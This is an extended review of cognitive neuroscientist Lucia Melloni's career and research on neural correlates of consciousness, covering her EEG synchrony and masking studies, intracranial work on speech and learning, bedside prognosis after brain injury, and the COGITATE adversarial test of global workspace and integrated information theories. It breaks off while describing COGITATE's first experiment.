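# Lucia Melloni: career and research in the neuroscience of consciousness

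## Training in Santiago and Frankfurt, and the search for brain signals of awareness (1995–2012)

Lucia Melloni is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies what happens in the brain when a person becomes conscious of something. She is a professor at Ruhr-Universität Bochum in Germany and one of three leaders of COGITATE, a consortium that tests rival theories of consciousness against each other.

Melloni trained as a psychologist in Chile. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' curriculum vitae, *Prof. Lucia Melloni, PhD*, the Catholic University in Santiago awarded her a bachelor's degree in social sciences and humanities in 1995, a psychology degree equivalent to a master's in 2000, and a doctorate in psychology in 2006. Although the doctorate is Chilean, she did research for it at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, and biographies tend to credit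 it to Frankfurt as well. The University of Göttingen's *Prof. Dr. Lucia Melloni*, for instance, names both institutions, while the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) profile, *Lucia Melloni*, lists only the Santiago university.

From 2006 to 2008 Melloni was a postdoctoral fellow in the neurology department of Goethe University, also in Frankfurt. In 2008 she started a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, in the department of the neurophysiologist Wolf Singer. She led the group until 2017, while also holding posts in New York from 2012. In these years she collaborated mainly with Singer and with Eugenio Rodriguez, who held positions in both Santiago and Frankfurt.

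### Comparing the seen with the unseen

The three of them were looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of brain events that together suffice for a particular conscious experience. Researchers usually look for these by showing people the same thing many times, under conditions in which they see it only some of the time, and subtracting the brain response when they don't see it from the response when they do. A common method is masking, in which the experimenter flashes a word for a few hundredths of a second between two meaningless patterns. With the right patterns, the viewer reports seeing no word. The brain still processes the hidden word, sometimes as far as its meaning, so the processing that seen and unseen words have in common cannot be enough for awareness.

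Researchers' findings depend a good deal on their recording method. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal, making its source hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the faint magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical currents. Its timing is similar to EEG's, and it usually locates the source better. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active. It locates activity to within millimetres but can barely detect fast rhythms. Intracranial EEG uses electrodes surgically placed in or on the brain for medical reasons, usually in people being assessed for epilepsy surgery. It is precise in both time and location, but only where a patient has electrodes.

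Different neurons respond to an object's colour, outline and motion, yet a person sees one object, so the brain must somehow mark which active neurons belong together. Singer and colleagues proposed that it does this through neural synchrony, a stable timing relation between the electrical rhythms of separate groups of neurons. The first support came from recordings in cats. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a review, describes how coherently moving patterns produced synchrony at 40 to 60 cycles per second (Hz) in the animals' visual cortex. When a cat's two eyes received incompatible images, synchrony tracked the image the cat perceived. These rhythms fall in the gamma range, which starts at about 30 Hz. Francis Crick and Christof Koch built on such findings in what became known as the 40 Hz hypothesis, which holds that synchronised gamma activity is itself a correlate of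 conscious perception.

By the mid-2000s several laboratories had reported more synchrony when people saw a stimulus than when they missed it. But most had not distinguished synchrony within one small patch of cortex from synchrony between distant patches. When neurons within one patch fire in rhythm, the gamma signal at a single electrode gets stronger. Distant patches can lock their rhythms to each other without strengthening the signal at any one electrode.

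### The masked-word experiment of 2007

In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (2007), Melloni, Molina and colleagues tried to separate the two. Fifteen healthy native Spanish speakers, with a mean age of about 21, each did 320 trials while wearing a net of 64 scalp electrodes. In a trial, a pattern of squares and diamonds appeared for 67 milliseconds (ms), then a two-syllable Spanish noun for 33 ms, then another pattern for 67 ms. A second word followed 533 ms after the first, and the participant pressed a button to judge whether the two words were the same. The experimenters changed only the brightness of the patterns, which made the first word either easy to see or invisible. In control trials, a blank screen replaced the first word so that the team could subtract the brain's response to the patterns.

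The masking worked. Participants judged 94.5% of the visible words correctly and 52.2% of the invisible ones, which is chance level. To check that the brain still processed the invisible words, the team had twenty people in a separate experiment sort visible words as natural or man-made, unaware that a hidden word preceded each one. They answered 15 ms faster when the hidden word came from the same category (for example, "key" before "house" rather than before "dog").

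For each moment and frequency the team then computed two numbers. Amplitude, the strength of the rhythm at one electrode, stood for local activity. For coordination over distance they used the phase-locking value (PLV). Take two electrodes and note, in every trial, how far the rhythm at one runs ahead of the rhythm at the other. Draw that difference as an arrow of length one pointing at the corresponding angle, and average the arrows over all N trials:

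PLV = | (1/N) · Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂)) |

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases, or positions within the cycle, at the two electrodes. If the lag is the same in every trial, the arrows line up and the value is 1. If the lag varies at random they cancel, and the value approaches 0. With 64 electrodes there are 2,016 pairs.

| When | Signal | Seen compared with unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| 80–130 ms after the first word | Synchrony between electrodes, 50–57 Hz | Higher for seen |
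| 80–130 ms after the first word | Gamma strength at electrodes, 50–57 Hz | No difference |
| 130–430 ms after the first word | Positive wave over the front and middle of the scalp, peaking at 240 ms | Larger for seen |
| While holding the first word in memory | Slow theta rhythm over the front, 5–6 Hz | Stronger for seen |
| 10–40 ms after the second word | Synchrony and gamma strength, 67–80 Hz | Both higher for seen |
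| 155–230 ms after the second word | Gamma strength, 36–85 Hz | No difference |

The paper's claim rests on the early window. Seen and unseen words produced local gamma activity of similar strength in similar places, but only seen words briefly synchronized the signals at electrodes over the back, upper rear and front of the head, in both hemispheres. Melloni and colleagues interpreted the later differences as signs of what happens after a word becomes conscious, when people hold it in memory and then anticipate the second word. They proposed that the early burst of long-distance synchrony lets a word into consciousness, but left open whether the burst is the experience itself or only starts it.

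This put them partly in agreement with the global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. They suggested that synchrony might trigger the broadcast. But they noted that GNWT predicts sustained activity, while the burst they observed lasted about 100 ms.

The evidence for the early synchrony difference is statistically weak (p = 0.044, with fifteen people), and the team tested it in a window chosen because a search of the data had shown a difference there. A further analysis with a different correction for brightness produced a similar result. Another standard worry with scalp recordings is that one source spreading through the skull to many electrodes can look like synchrony. The team had decent replies to this. Such spread is instantaneous and should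 be strongest between neighbouring electrodes, but they found varied time lags and more locking between distant sites.

Better support came from *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* (2009), in which Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues recorded from inside the skulls of ten patients who viewed masked and unmasked words. Masked words produced gamma activity in many areas but no coherent activity over long distances. A different laboratory had thus found the 2007 contrast again with a more direct measurement.

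### The eye-movement objection

A year after the masked-word paper, Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg, Leon Deouell and colleagues in Jerusalem raised a problem for scalp gamma research. In *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades* (2008), they recorded EEG and tracked eye movements at the same time. Even when people fixate on a point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps, called miniature saccades. Each jump comes with an electrical spike so brief that its energy spreads over the gamma range. People make fewer of these jumps just after something changes on a screen, then more than usual at about 200 to 300 ms. Averaged over many trials, the spikes produce a hump of gamma at 200 to 300 ms that looks like a brain response to the picture. The researchers concluded that this hump was the gamma response most commonly reported in EEG.

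In a 2009 letter to *Neuron* responding to the Jerusalem paper, Melloni, Schwiedrzik and colleagues accepted that eye movements can contaminate EEG but called it premature to explain all scalp gamma that way. They objected that the Jerusalem team had measured every electrode against one on the nose, a choice known to exaggerate signals from the eyes. They also pointed out that some earlier studies had found gamma effects confined to a narrow band of frequencies, which a spike would not produce. Discarding every trial with a miniature saccade, they added, might also discard real brain activity if the two tend to occur together. They proposed a test based on the fact that the spike is stronger on one side of the head depending on which way the eyes jump. If the gamma response came from the eyes, it should be stronger on the same side.

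Yuval-Greenberg, Keren and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Letter*, reported that it did. They added that the gamma response coincided with the start of the eye movement, and that anyone who believed in a brain rhythm perfectly timed to the eyes' jumps now had to show it. They also denied having dismissed all scalp gamma. Their target was the brief, broadband hump, and among the suspect cases they named one in Melloni's own 2007 data, about 200 ms after the second word. (A reader called Kelly (2010), in *Article on eye movement artifacts & website for passive electrode products*, reposted both letters to an EEG mailing list with the remark "I love a good methodology fight.")

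The Jerusalem group had the stronger case on the broadband hump. The letter from Frankfurt suggested possible ways around the criticism but gave no new data, and the one test it proposed went against it. The damage to the 2007 paper is limited, because the hump, listed in the last row of the table above, did not differ between seen and unseen words, and the main claim does not rest on it. The early synchrony is less open to the criticism because it was narrow in frequency and came without any rise in gamma strength, but small eye movements have not been entirely ruled out. Counted from the first pattern instead of the word, the synchrony falls at roughly 150 to 200 ms, at the edge of the suspect period, and the 2007 team screened out large eye movements without tracking small ones.

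In *(Micro)Saccades, corollary activity and cortical oscillations* (2009), Melloni, Schwiedrzik, Rodriguez and Singer also proposed that eye movements are part of how vision works, as well as a source of interference in recordings. They suggested that when the brain commands an eye movement, related signals prepare the visual areas for incoming input and interact with ongoing brain rhythms. Miniature saccades might use this mechanism during long fixations. The proposal did not resolve doubts about any particular scalp result.

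### Narrowing the claims

Over the next three years, the Frankfurt group's own experiments did more than its critics had to limit what anyone could conclude from differences in brain activity between seen and unseen stimuli.

Researchers had argued for years over whether awareness arises early, at around 100 ms, or late, at around 300 ms. For *Expectations Change the Signatures and Timing of Electrophysiological Correlates of Perceptual Awareness* (2011), Melloni, Schwiedrzik and three colleagues separately varied how clear a stimulus was and whether people knew what to expect. According to the Max Planck Society's *Expectations speed up conscious perception*, participants watched a symbol emerge from visual noise over a series of increasingly clear images, then saw the series in reverse. The second time, they knew which symbol to look for and recognised it in images that had been much too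 unclear the first time.

The EEG signal that accompanied seeing also shifted, coming at about 200 ms when people had a suitable expectation and about 300 ms when they did not, according to *The latency of visual consciousness is variable*, a commentary on Melloni's later account of the work. So awareness has no fixed latency, and an early signal in one experiment need not contradict a late one in another. Researchers therefore cannot identify the correlate of consciousness by its timing alone. In Medical Xpress' *Expectations speed up conscious perception* (2011), Singer concluded that earlier studies may have wrongly attributed EEG activity to consciousness because they relied so heavily on the order of events to interpret it.

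In the same period the group asked whether people can learn to see what they at first miss. Melloni and Schwiedrzik (2010) described this as one of the central questions of their work in *Bewusste Wahrnehmung als dynamischer und plastischer Prozess*. Melloni later said that people can learn to do this.

The other limit was in the logic of the method. In "Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness" (2012), Jaan Aru, Talis Bachmann, Singer and Melloni argued that comparing seen with unseen trials picks up the prerequisites and consequences of an experience along with its neural correlate. If a person is more attentive in some trials, the visual areas process the stimulus better and the person is more likely to see it. Visual processing will therefore differ between seen and unseen trials, even if the better processing is only a prerequisite of the experience. Once the person has seen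 the stimulus, they remember it and prepare an answer, and the brain activity behind this will also differ, though it is a consequence of the experience. In his doctoral thesis, Aru called the prerequisites NCC-pr and the consequences NCC-co, to distinguish them from the neural correlate proper, the NCC. Tom de Graaf's group published much the same argument, also in 2012.

Other researchers took up the point about consequences. The psychologist Michael Pitts and his team cited the Frankfurt argument and designed experiments in which people clearly saw shapes that had nothing to do with their task (Pitts et al., 2014). They wanted to test whether gamma activity and the P3, a late positive wave that many had taken for a mark of awareness, accompany seeing something or using what one has seen. Cohen et al. (2024) note that a main part of the P3 disappears in later studies in which people don't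 report what they see. This also bears on the 2007 results, in which the wave peaking at 240 ms resembled another part of the P3. The authors had already linked that wave to memory.

Aru and Melloni studied the problem of prerequisites themselves, using intracranial recordings. A group in Israel had reported in 2009 that gamma activity in the higher visual areas rises sharply when a patient recognises a picture, and took this as evidence that awareness arises locally, in the visual cortex. In *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect Conscious Perception*, Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012) reasoned that if this activity is the correlate of awareness, it should rise when a patient sees the picture, regardless of what enables them to see it.

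They worked with six epilepsy patients at the University of Bonn. In each block of the experiment, the patients first studied a set of clear photographs of people. They then saw photographs degraded with either more or less visual noise for 150 ms each, some from the studied set and some new, and said whether they had seen a person. The patients said yes more often when a picture had less noise and also when they had already studied it, and the two effects were similar in size. Both effects also appeared in 24 healthy volunteers.

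Seven electrodes, in five of the patients, responded specifically to pictures with a person in them. At five of the seven, gamma was stronger when the patient reported seeing the person, as the Israeli group had found. At six, it was stronger when the picture was less noisy. Studying the picture beforehand changed what the patients said they saw, but made no reliable difference to gamma at any of the seven electrodes. Local gamma therefore followed the quality of the incoming evidence rather than what the patients experienced.

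The finding of no effect came from only seven electrodes. Aru and colleagues calculated that they had about a 90% chance of detecting a 30% change in gamma, so they could have missed a smaller one. Having studied a picture might also make people readier to say yes without changing what they see. This seems less likely because the patients rarely claimed to see anyone in pictures that showed only background, and eight further volunteers who rated their perception on an 11-point scale gave the same pattern, though memory could also have biased their ratings. Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, reached a similar conclusion using MEG in 25 people. When faces were at the threshold of visibility, gamma did not differ significantly between trials in which people saw a face and those in which they did not.

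The 2012 result fits the 2007 one, in which local gamma also had not distinguished seen from unseen words, but it leaves the more ambitious half of the 2007 claim, about long-distance synchrony, untested. The Bonn patients had too few electrodes in too few places to test whether long-distance synchrony rises with prior knowledge as well as with clearer pictures. By the group's own argument, it would have to rise with both to count as a correlate of consciousness rather than a prerequisite. Melloni came to think that synchrony could not be the whole mechanism. She told Albury (2024), in *An introduction to 2024 Keynote Speaker Lucia Melloni*, that during some epileptic seizures the brain is more synchronised than ever and the person loses consciousness, so some other ingredient had to be missing.

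## Intracranial recordings in New York and a research group in Frankfurt (2012–2024)

In 2012, while still leading her group in Singer's department, Melloni took two posts in New York. From then on she worked on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2015 she also joined a second Frankfurt institute, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, whose curriculum vitae of her gives these dates:

| Years | Institution | Post |
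|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | Columbia University | Research scientist, psychiatry and neurosurgery |
| 2012–2020 | New York University (NYU) School of Medicine | Assistant professor of neurology |
| 2015–2017 | NYU School of Medicine | Director of intracranial neurophysiology |
| 2015–2017 | Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics | Visiting scientist |
| From 2017 | Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics | Tenured research group leader |
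| From 2020 | NYU School of Medicine | Research professor of neurology |

Since 2017 she has led the research group Neural Circuits, Consciousness, and Cognition. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Research Group Neural Circuits, Consciousness, and Cognition*, the group studies how people see, why an experience feels the way it does, and how experiences affect memory.

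### Working with epilepsy patients

In New York, Melloni had regular access to epilepsy patients with intracranial electrodes. These patients stay in hospital at NYU's epilepsy centre while doctors locate where their seizures start, and some volunteer for experiments in the meantime. The 2012 study of degraded photographs had relied on seven electrodes, but a single NYU patient often has around a hundred or more. Some sit on the surface of the brain, and others are on thin probes that reach deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories and whose activity scalp EEG hardly picks up.

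The drawback is that researchers can't choose where the electrodes go. Coverage differs from patient to patient, and some areas have many electrodes while others have none, so researchers can't average the same spot across a group as they do with scalp electrodes. They usually pool the electrodes of all patients instead, which means a few patients with many electrodes in the right place can dominate a result. Samples are also small, and every patient has a brain disorder. Many studies treat activity above about 70 Hz as a stand-in for the firing of nearby neurons, but Leszczyński, Melloni and colleagues found in macaque monkeys in 2020 that the two don't always change together.

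Melloni also worked with a former critic, Leon Deouell, whose group had raised the eye-movement objection. They co-authored two intracranial studies led by Tal Golan in 2016 and 2017. The first examined why people hardly notice their own blinks. It linked the unbroken experience of seeing to the brain suppressing its usual burst of activity when an image vanishes, rather than to the brain filling in the missing picture.

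### Tagging phrases and sentences by their rate

Speech reaches the ear as an almost continuous stream, yet listeners hear words, phrases and sentences in it. In *Cortical tracking of hierarchical linguistic structures in connected speech* (2016), Nai Ding, Melloni (the second author) and three colleagues tested whether brain activity follows the timing of these units. They used frequency tagging, presenting each kind of unit at its own fixed rate so that a brain response to it would appear at a known frequency.

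Suppose a synthetic voice pronounces one syllable every 250 ms, without pauses or intonation. In "fat rat sensed fear", each word is one syllable, the first two words form a phrase, the last two form another, and all four make a sentence. The rates follow from the durations:

- syllables: 1 / 0.25 s = 4 Hz
- phrases: 1 / 0.5 s = 2 Hz
- sentences: 1 / 1 s = 1 Hz

The loudness of the sound rises and falls four times a second and has no rhythm at 1 or 2 Hz. If the brain only followed the sound, its activity would show a single peak, at 4 Hz. Peaks at 2 and 1 Hz must come from the listener grouping the syllables.

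*Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses* (2022) recounts that the MEG recordings showed a 4 Hz peak even when English speakers listened to Mandarin, which they did not understand. Peaks at 1 and 2 Hz appeared when Chinese and English speakers listened to their own language. In intracranial recordings from epilepsy patients, these slower responses came from temporal and frontal areas involved in language.

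Researchers have since argued about what the peaks mean. Ding, Melloni and colleagues took them as evidence that listeners use grammar to build sentences level by level. *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* offers a simpler explanation, in which the brain needs only to represent single words. Sentences like the one above all follow the order adjective, noun, verb, noun. In a stream of these sentences, an adjective occurs once a second and a noun twice, so brain activity that differs only between kinds of word would peak at 1 and 2 Hz even if the listener never combined the words.

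Intonation is another possible explanation for the peaks. The synthetic speech had none, but listeners may imagine it, with pauses that tend to fall at the edges of phrases. *Overt and implicit prosody* concluded that both real and imagined intonation contribute to the peaks. *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking* (2024) adds that the order in which words recur matters as well as the structure they form. Melloni and her co-authors had better evidence for their argument that the odds of one word following another could not explain the peaks, because they had tested this in control experiments.

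Melloni, Ding and two colleagues also discussed a mathematical problem in another 2016 paper. A response that repeats once a second without being a smooth wave contains energy at 2, 3 and 4 Hz as well, so a peak at 2 Hz is not enough to show that the brain marks phrases.

In these artificial streams, grammar, word class and imagined intonation all change at the same rates, which makes them hard to separate. In *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units* (2022), Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues used natural speech instead. They recorded EEG from 38 Dutch speakers and measured how closely brain activity at 1.1 to 2.1 Hz, the rate at which phrases came, matched the sound and the syntax. The match was closer for ordinary sentences than for material with less grammar and fewer real words. It did not differ between phrases whose meaning follows from their words and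 idioms, whose meaning does not. These results favour a role for structure, though a looser one than the 2016 paper proposed. They do not settle whether these rhythms help build a sentence's structure or only follow it once something else has built it, a question from *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* (2017).

### Learning hidden words

Frequency tagging works without grammar or even real words. *Learning hierarchical sequence representations across human cortex and hippocampus* (Henin, Turk-Browne and colleagues, 2021) used it to observe people learning. Melloni was the last author, a position that usually goes to a study's senior researcher.

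At NYU, 17 patients listened to two streams made from the same twelve syllables, at four per second. In one, the syllables formed four invented words, such as "tupiro" and "golabu", which followed each other in random order without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. After a word ended, each of the other three words had a one-in-three chance of coming next. In the other stream, the syllables came in random order. Each word lasted 750 ms, so a brain that had learned the words should show activity at 1.33 Hz, and only during the stream with words. The researchers didn't tell the patients about the words and only asked them to press a key whenever a syllable was repeated.

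Sixteen of the 17 patients showed the 1.33 Hz response to the structured stream, while no electrode showed it during the random stream. At some electrodes the response appeared within 50 words, or less than 40 seconds. The patients also reacted faster to repeated syllables in the structured stream (733 ms on average) than in the random one (917 ms). But when they later had to pick the invented words out of pairs, they got 45% right, no better than guessing. Healthy volunteers got 57%. A visual version, in which abstract images came in fixed pairs, gave much the same results in 12 patients, six of whom had also done the listening task. All 12 showed a response at the rate of the pairs.

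Electrodes that followed both syllables and words lay mainly in the superior temporal gyrus, which handles early stages of hearing. Those that followed only words lay in the inferior frontal gyrus and the front of the temporal lobe. To find out what each area encoded, the team compared the activity patterns that different syllables produced. If an area stores whole words, syllables from the same word should come to produce similar patterns. If it stores a syllable's position within a word, all first syllables should produce similar patterns.

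| Electrodes | What they encoded for sounds | What they encoded for images |
|---|---|---|
| Following single items and learned units | How predictable the syllable was | How predictable the image was |
| Following learned units only | Position in the word, and which word | Predictability and position in the pair |
| In the hippocampus | Which word | Which pair |

The evidence that the brain tracks the hidden words is strong because almost every patient showed this tracking. The division of labour in the table is less certain because, for this analysis, the team pooled the 3,689 electrodes from 23 patients and tested the differences on 200 random redraws from the pool. This test can show that no single electrode drives a result, but it reveals little about how much patients vary. The patterns also appeared only in the raw signal, not in high-frequency activity.

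Later work supports part of the hippocampal finding. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (2024) reports recordings of single neurons in patients watching sequences of pictures. Neurons in the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex gradually came to encode the order of the pictures, although the patients again received no instructions. However, the neurons' activity also reflected how probable the next picture was, which Henin and colleagues had found only in the cortex.

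Henin and colleagues say the patients failed to recognise the words because epilepsy had damaged the kind of memory that the recognition test requires. Whatever the cause, a person's brain can track a unit that the person can't pick out a few minutes later, so tracking alone is poor evidence of awareness.

### Speech tracking at the bedside

This matters most for people who cannot respond. After a severe head injury, some patients still do not follow commands once sedation has worn off, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. Some of these patients are conscious, and researchers can detect this in a few of them by asking them to imagine a movement and looking for the matching brain activity. But the task requires sustained attention and memory, so it probably misses others. A test that plays a stream of sentences requires patients only to listen.

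In *Characterizing Neural Entrainment to Hierarchical Linguistic Units using Electroencephalography (EEG)* (2017), Ding, Melloni and colleagues adapted frequency tagging to EEG, which a technician can record at the bedside. Sokoliuk, Degano and colleagues then tried the method in intensive care in Birmingham, England, in *Covert speech comprehension predicts recovery from acute unresponsive states* (2021). Melloni helped to conceive and design that study, while others collected and analysed the data and drafted the paper.

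The team screened 139 patients and recruited 28. They could compare EEG with recovery in 17 of them after three months and 16 after six. Each patient heard 72 sequences of twelve sentences, such as "sharp knife cuts meat", at one word every 320 ms. Words came at 3.125 Hz, phrases at 1.56 Hz and sentences at 0.78 Hz. For each rate, the team measured whether the brain's rhythm was at the same point in its cycle in every sequence. This measure resembles the phase-locking value of the 2007 experiment, but it compares one electrode's signal across repeated trials rather than the signals from two electrodes.

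How well a patient's brain tracked phrases and sentences together was related to recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.64 at three months and 0.75 at six. None of 1,000 comparison frequencies correlated as strongly. Tracking of single words had no reliable relation to recovery. Combined with the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard bedside score of responsiveness, phrase and sentence tracking accounted for 59% of the variation in outcome at six months, about 30 percentage points more than the scale alone.

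These numbers come from very few people and mostly reflect their responses to phrases. On their own, those responses correlated with outcome at 0.63 and 0.81. Responses to sentences correlated at only 0.44 and 0.38, which could be chance in a group this size. The team found a cut-off that correctly sorted all eleven patients with a "good" outcome at six months and four of the five who had died or were in a vegetative state. But they derived the cut-off from the same 16 patients, and seven of the eleven were still severely disabled. The method can't help patients whose injury has damaged their language areas. It showed promise as an addition to existing tests, and *Residual Language Abilities Correlate With Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2026) has since linked responses in a simpler phrase test to both diagnosis and recovery.

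The patients who tracked sentences were not necessarily conscious of them. Sokoliuk and colleagues noted that the response vanishes in sleep and in listeners who don't know the language, which suggests that it needs conscious comprehension. *The Influence of Auditory Attention on Rhythmic Speech Tracking* (2021), which Melloni co-wrote with several of the same researchers, more cautiously proposes that the response may show only the survival of networks a patient will need to become conscious later. This caution seems right, because the NYU patients could not recognise what they had learned.

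### Prediction and memory

Melloni also continued her earlier work on expectation. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Neural mechanisms by which the brain predictively controls perception and cognition* describes a programme that combined MEG and fMRI with intracranial recordings, some from separate layers of the cortex. Melloni concluded that prediction works in similar ways in different senses. In a 2018 intracranial study of hearing, Ryszard Auksztulewicz, Melloni and colleagues found that the brain separately handles predictions about what sound will come and predictions about when it will come.

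*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words during ordinary listening. Melloni was one of its 32 authors. Nine patients with 1,339 electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast, and the team compared their brain activity with the workings of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts each word from those before it. Brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 ms before it began. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity beforehand matched the wrong prediction. About 400 ms after the word began, activity was higher the less probable GPT-2 had rated the word. Because neighbouring words tend to go together, lingering traces of earlier words could look like prediction. The effect remained when the team removed information about the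 previous word, though links between more distant words might still contribute. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) extended the comparison to the successive layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2. The order of the layers matched the timing of activity in Broca's area, a language region of the frontal lobe.

Melloni worked with Yi Pu, Charan Ranganath and Xiangzhen Kong on how people remember the order of events. In a 2022 paper, they argued that the boundary between events resets the mental context to which memories are attached. In 2023, she and Darinka Trübutschek reported that people differ in how strongly their next judgement is biased by what they have just seen, and that these differences remain stable even when the task becomes more complex.

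## Leading COGITATE: a joint test of two theories of consciousness (2018–2025)

While Melloni was building up her group in Frankfurt, consciousness research had too many theories. A 2021 survey counted 29, according to The New York Times (2025). Researchers typically devised a theory, ran experiments that supported it and argued that it was better than the others. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," Melloni told the newspaper.

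She documented the problem with Michael Pitts and Liad Mudrik, who studies consciousness at Tel Aviv University. *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (Yaron, Melloni and colleagues, 2022) collected experiments whose authors had interpreted the results in light of at least one of four leading theories. The database covers 412 experiments from 365 papers, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which also funded COGITATE. The team could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. For example, supporters of GNWT used to treat a main part of the P3 wave as a sign of consciousness, but it depends on people reporting what they see. A researcher who asks for reports is therefore more likely to find evidence for GNWT.

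Melloni, Mudrik and Pitts wanted an adversarial collaboration instead, a study in which holders of opposing theories agree on the design and the predictions in advance. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2021) set out the steps in *Making the hard problem of consciousness easier*. The two sides identify where their theories differ most, commit to exact predictions there, and design experiments to test them. The fourth author was Christof Koch, by then a proponent of IIT. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long promoted the method, advised the project. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), he thought such a study could be worthwhile even if neither side changed its mind, because other people might change theirs.

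### From Seattle to *Nature*

The ARC-COGITATE consortium recounts its history in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. A small group met in Seattle in March 2018 to plan the collaboration. The project formally began in 2019 with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and that year the team deposited its first preregistration, a dated record of predictions and planned analyses made before the results are known. COGITATE was the first of five adversarial collaborations on consciousness that the foundation supported. Eleven institutions took part, and the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics coordinated them, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025).

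The pandemic closed the laboratories in early 2020, just as data collection was starting. The team finished the MEG and fMRI recordings after work resumed, but the intracranial recordings took longer. In December 2022 the team registered the final version of its analyses. It showed the full results to the theorists at a meeting in Paris, and Melloni presented them publicly in New York in June 2023. At the same event, Koch conceded that he had lost a bet made 25 years earlier with the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had bet that science would by then have found the seat of consciousness in the brain, and he gave Chalmers the wine he owed.

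Ferrante and colleagues submitted the paper to *Nature* that month. The journal accepted it in March 2025, after several rounds of revision, and published it on 30 April.

Melloni was involved at almost every stage. She, Mudrik and Pitts designed the collaboration, raised the money and wrote the first draft of the paper. They also managed the consortium with Tanya Brown, the project manager. Melloni was one of three principal investigators at the New York site, helped supervise the analysis of the intracranial data, and worked with three colleagues to curate the data for release. She is the paper's last and corresponding author.

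### Two theories and three disagreements

GNWT, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues in Paris, explains consciousness by what the brain does with information. Many local circuits process sensory input in parallel and unconsciously. If the activity representing something becomes strong enough, it sets off an "ignition", a sudden jump in activity across a network of neurons with long-range connections, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. This network makes the information available to other systems in the brain, and according to GNWT, being conscious of something is this broadcast. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) puts the start of ignition at about 250 ms after a stimulus appears.

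IIT, developed by Giulio Tononi and colleagues in Wisconsin, starts from experience. Its proponents list five properties that they think every experience has: it exists for the person having it, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified, and it has definite borders. They argue that a physical system with the same properties would need the power to affect itself as an irreducible whole, which they measure with a quantity called phi. Calculating phi would require working out how the system responds to every possible disturbance of its state, and how much of its power over itself disappears if one treats it as separate parts.

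Nobody can do that calculation for a human brain. IIT's proponents instead argue from anatomy that phi is probably highest in the posterior cortex, where neurons have dense, grid-like local connections. COGITATE therefore tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, not the mathematical or computational core of either theory. In the resulting *Nature* paper, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that after a failed prediction, a theorist can revise the anatomical claim and keep the core.

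The protocol listed five points of disagreement. The first experiment focused on three:

| Question | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must carry the information | Decoding works best from the posterior cortex, and adding prefrontal signals does not improve it |
| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Brief prefrontal ignition 0.3–0.5 s after an image appears and again after it disappears, with silence in between | Posterior activity for as long as the experience lasts |
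| Which areas synchronise? | Areas specialised for faces or objects with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Areas specialised for faces or objects with early visual areas, throughout the experience |

Both sides agreed beforehand how much each test would count. Synchrony was critical for both theories. Decoding, which meant training a computer classifier to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at, was critical for GNWT but not for IIT. IIT's proponents argued that their theory concerns the information a system has for itself, not what an outside observer can read from it.

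### The first experiment

Participants watched a stream of clearly visible images of faces, objects, letters and false fonts (letter-like shapes from no real alphabet). Each of the four categories had 20 members, shown from the front, the left or the right. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank screen until two seconds had passed.

In each block, participants pressed a button whenever they saw one of two targets, for example a particular face and a particular object. This made all faces and objects relevant to the task, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks, letters and false fonts were relevant, and faces and objects were not. Orientation and duration never mattered to the task. If the same brain activity distinguishes faces from objects in both kinds of block, the task is unlikely to explain it. The design partly responded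 to a problem Melloni and her co-authors raised in 2012, that brain activity linked to awareness may be a consequence of awareness.

The team made all the images easy to see, unlike in the 2007 experiment, which used masked words. If a predicted signal was missing, the theory's supporters could not blame a faint image. But without unseen images for comparison, the experiment could not separate conscious from unconscious processing. A second experiment was meant to provide that comparison.

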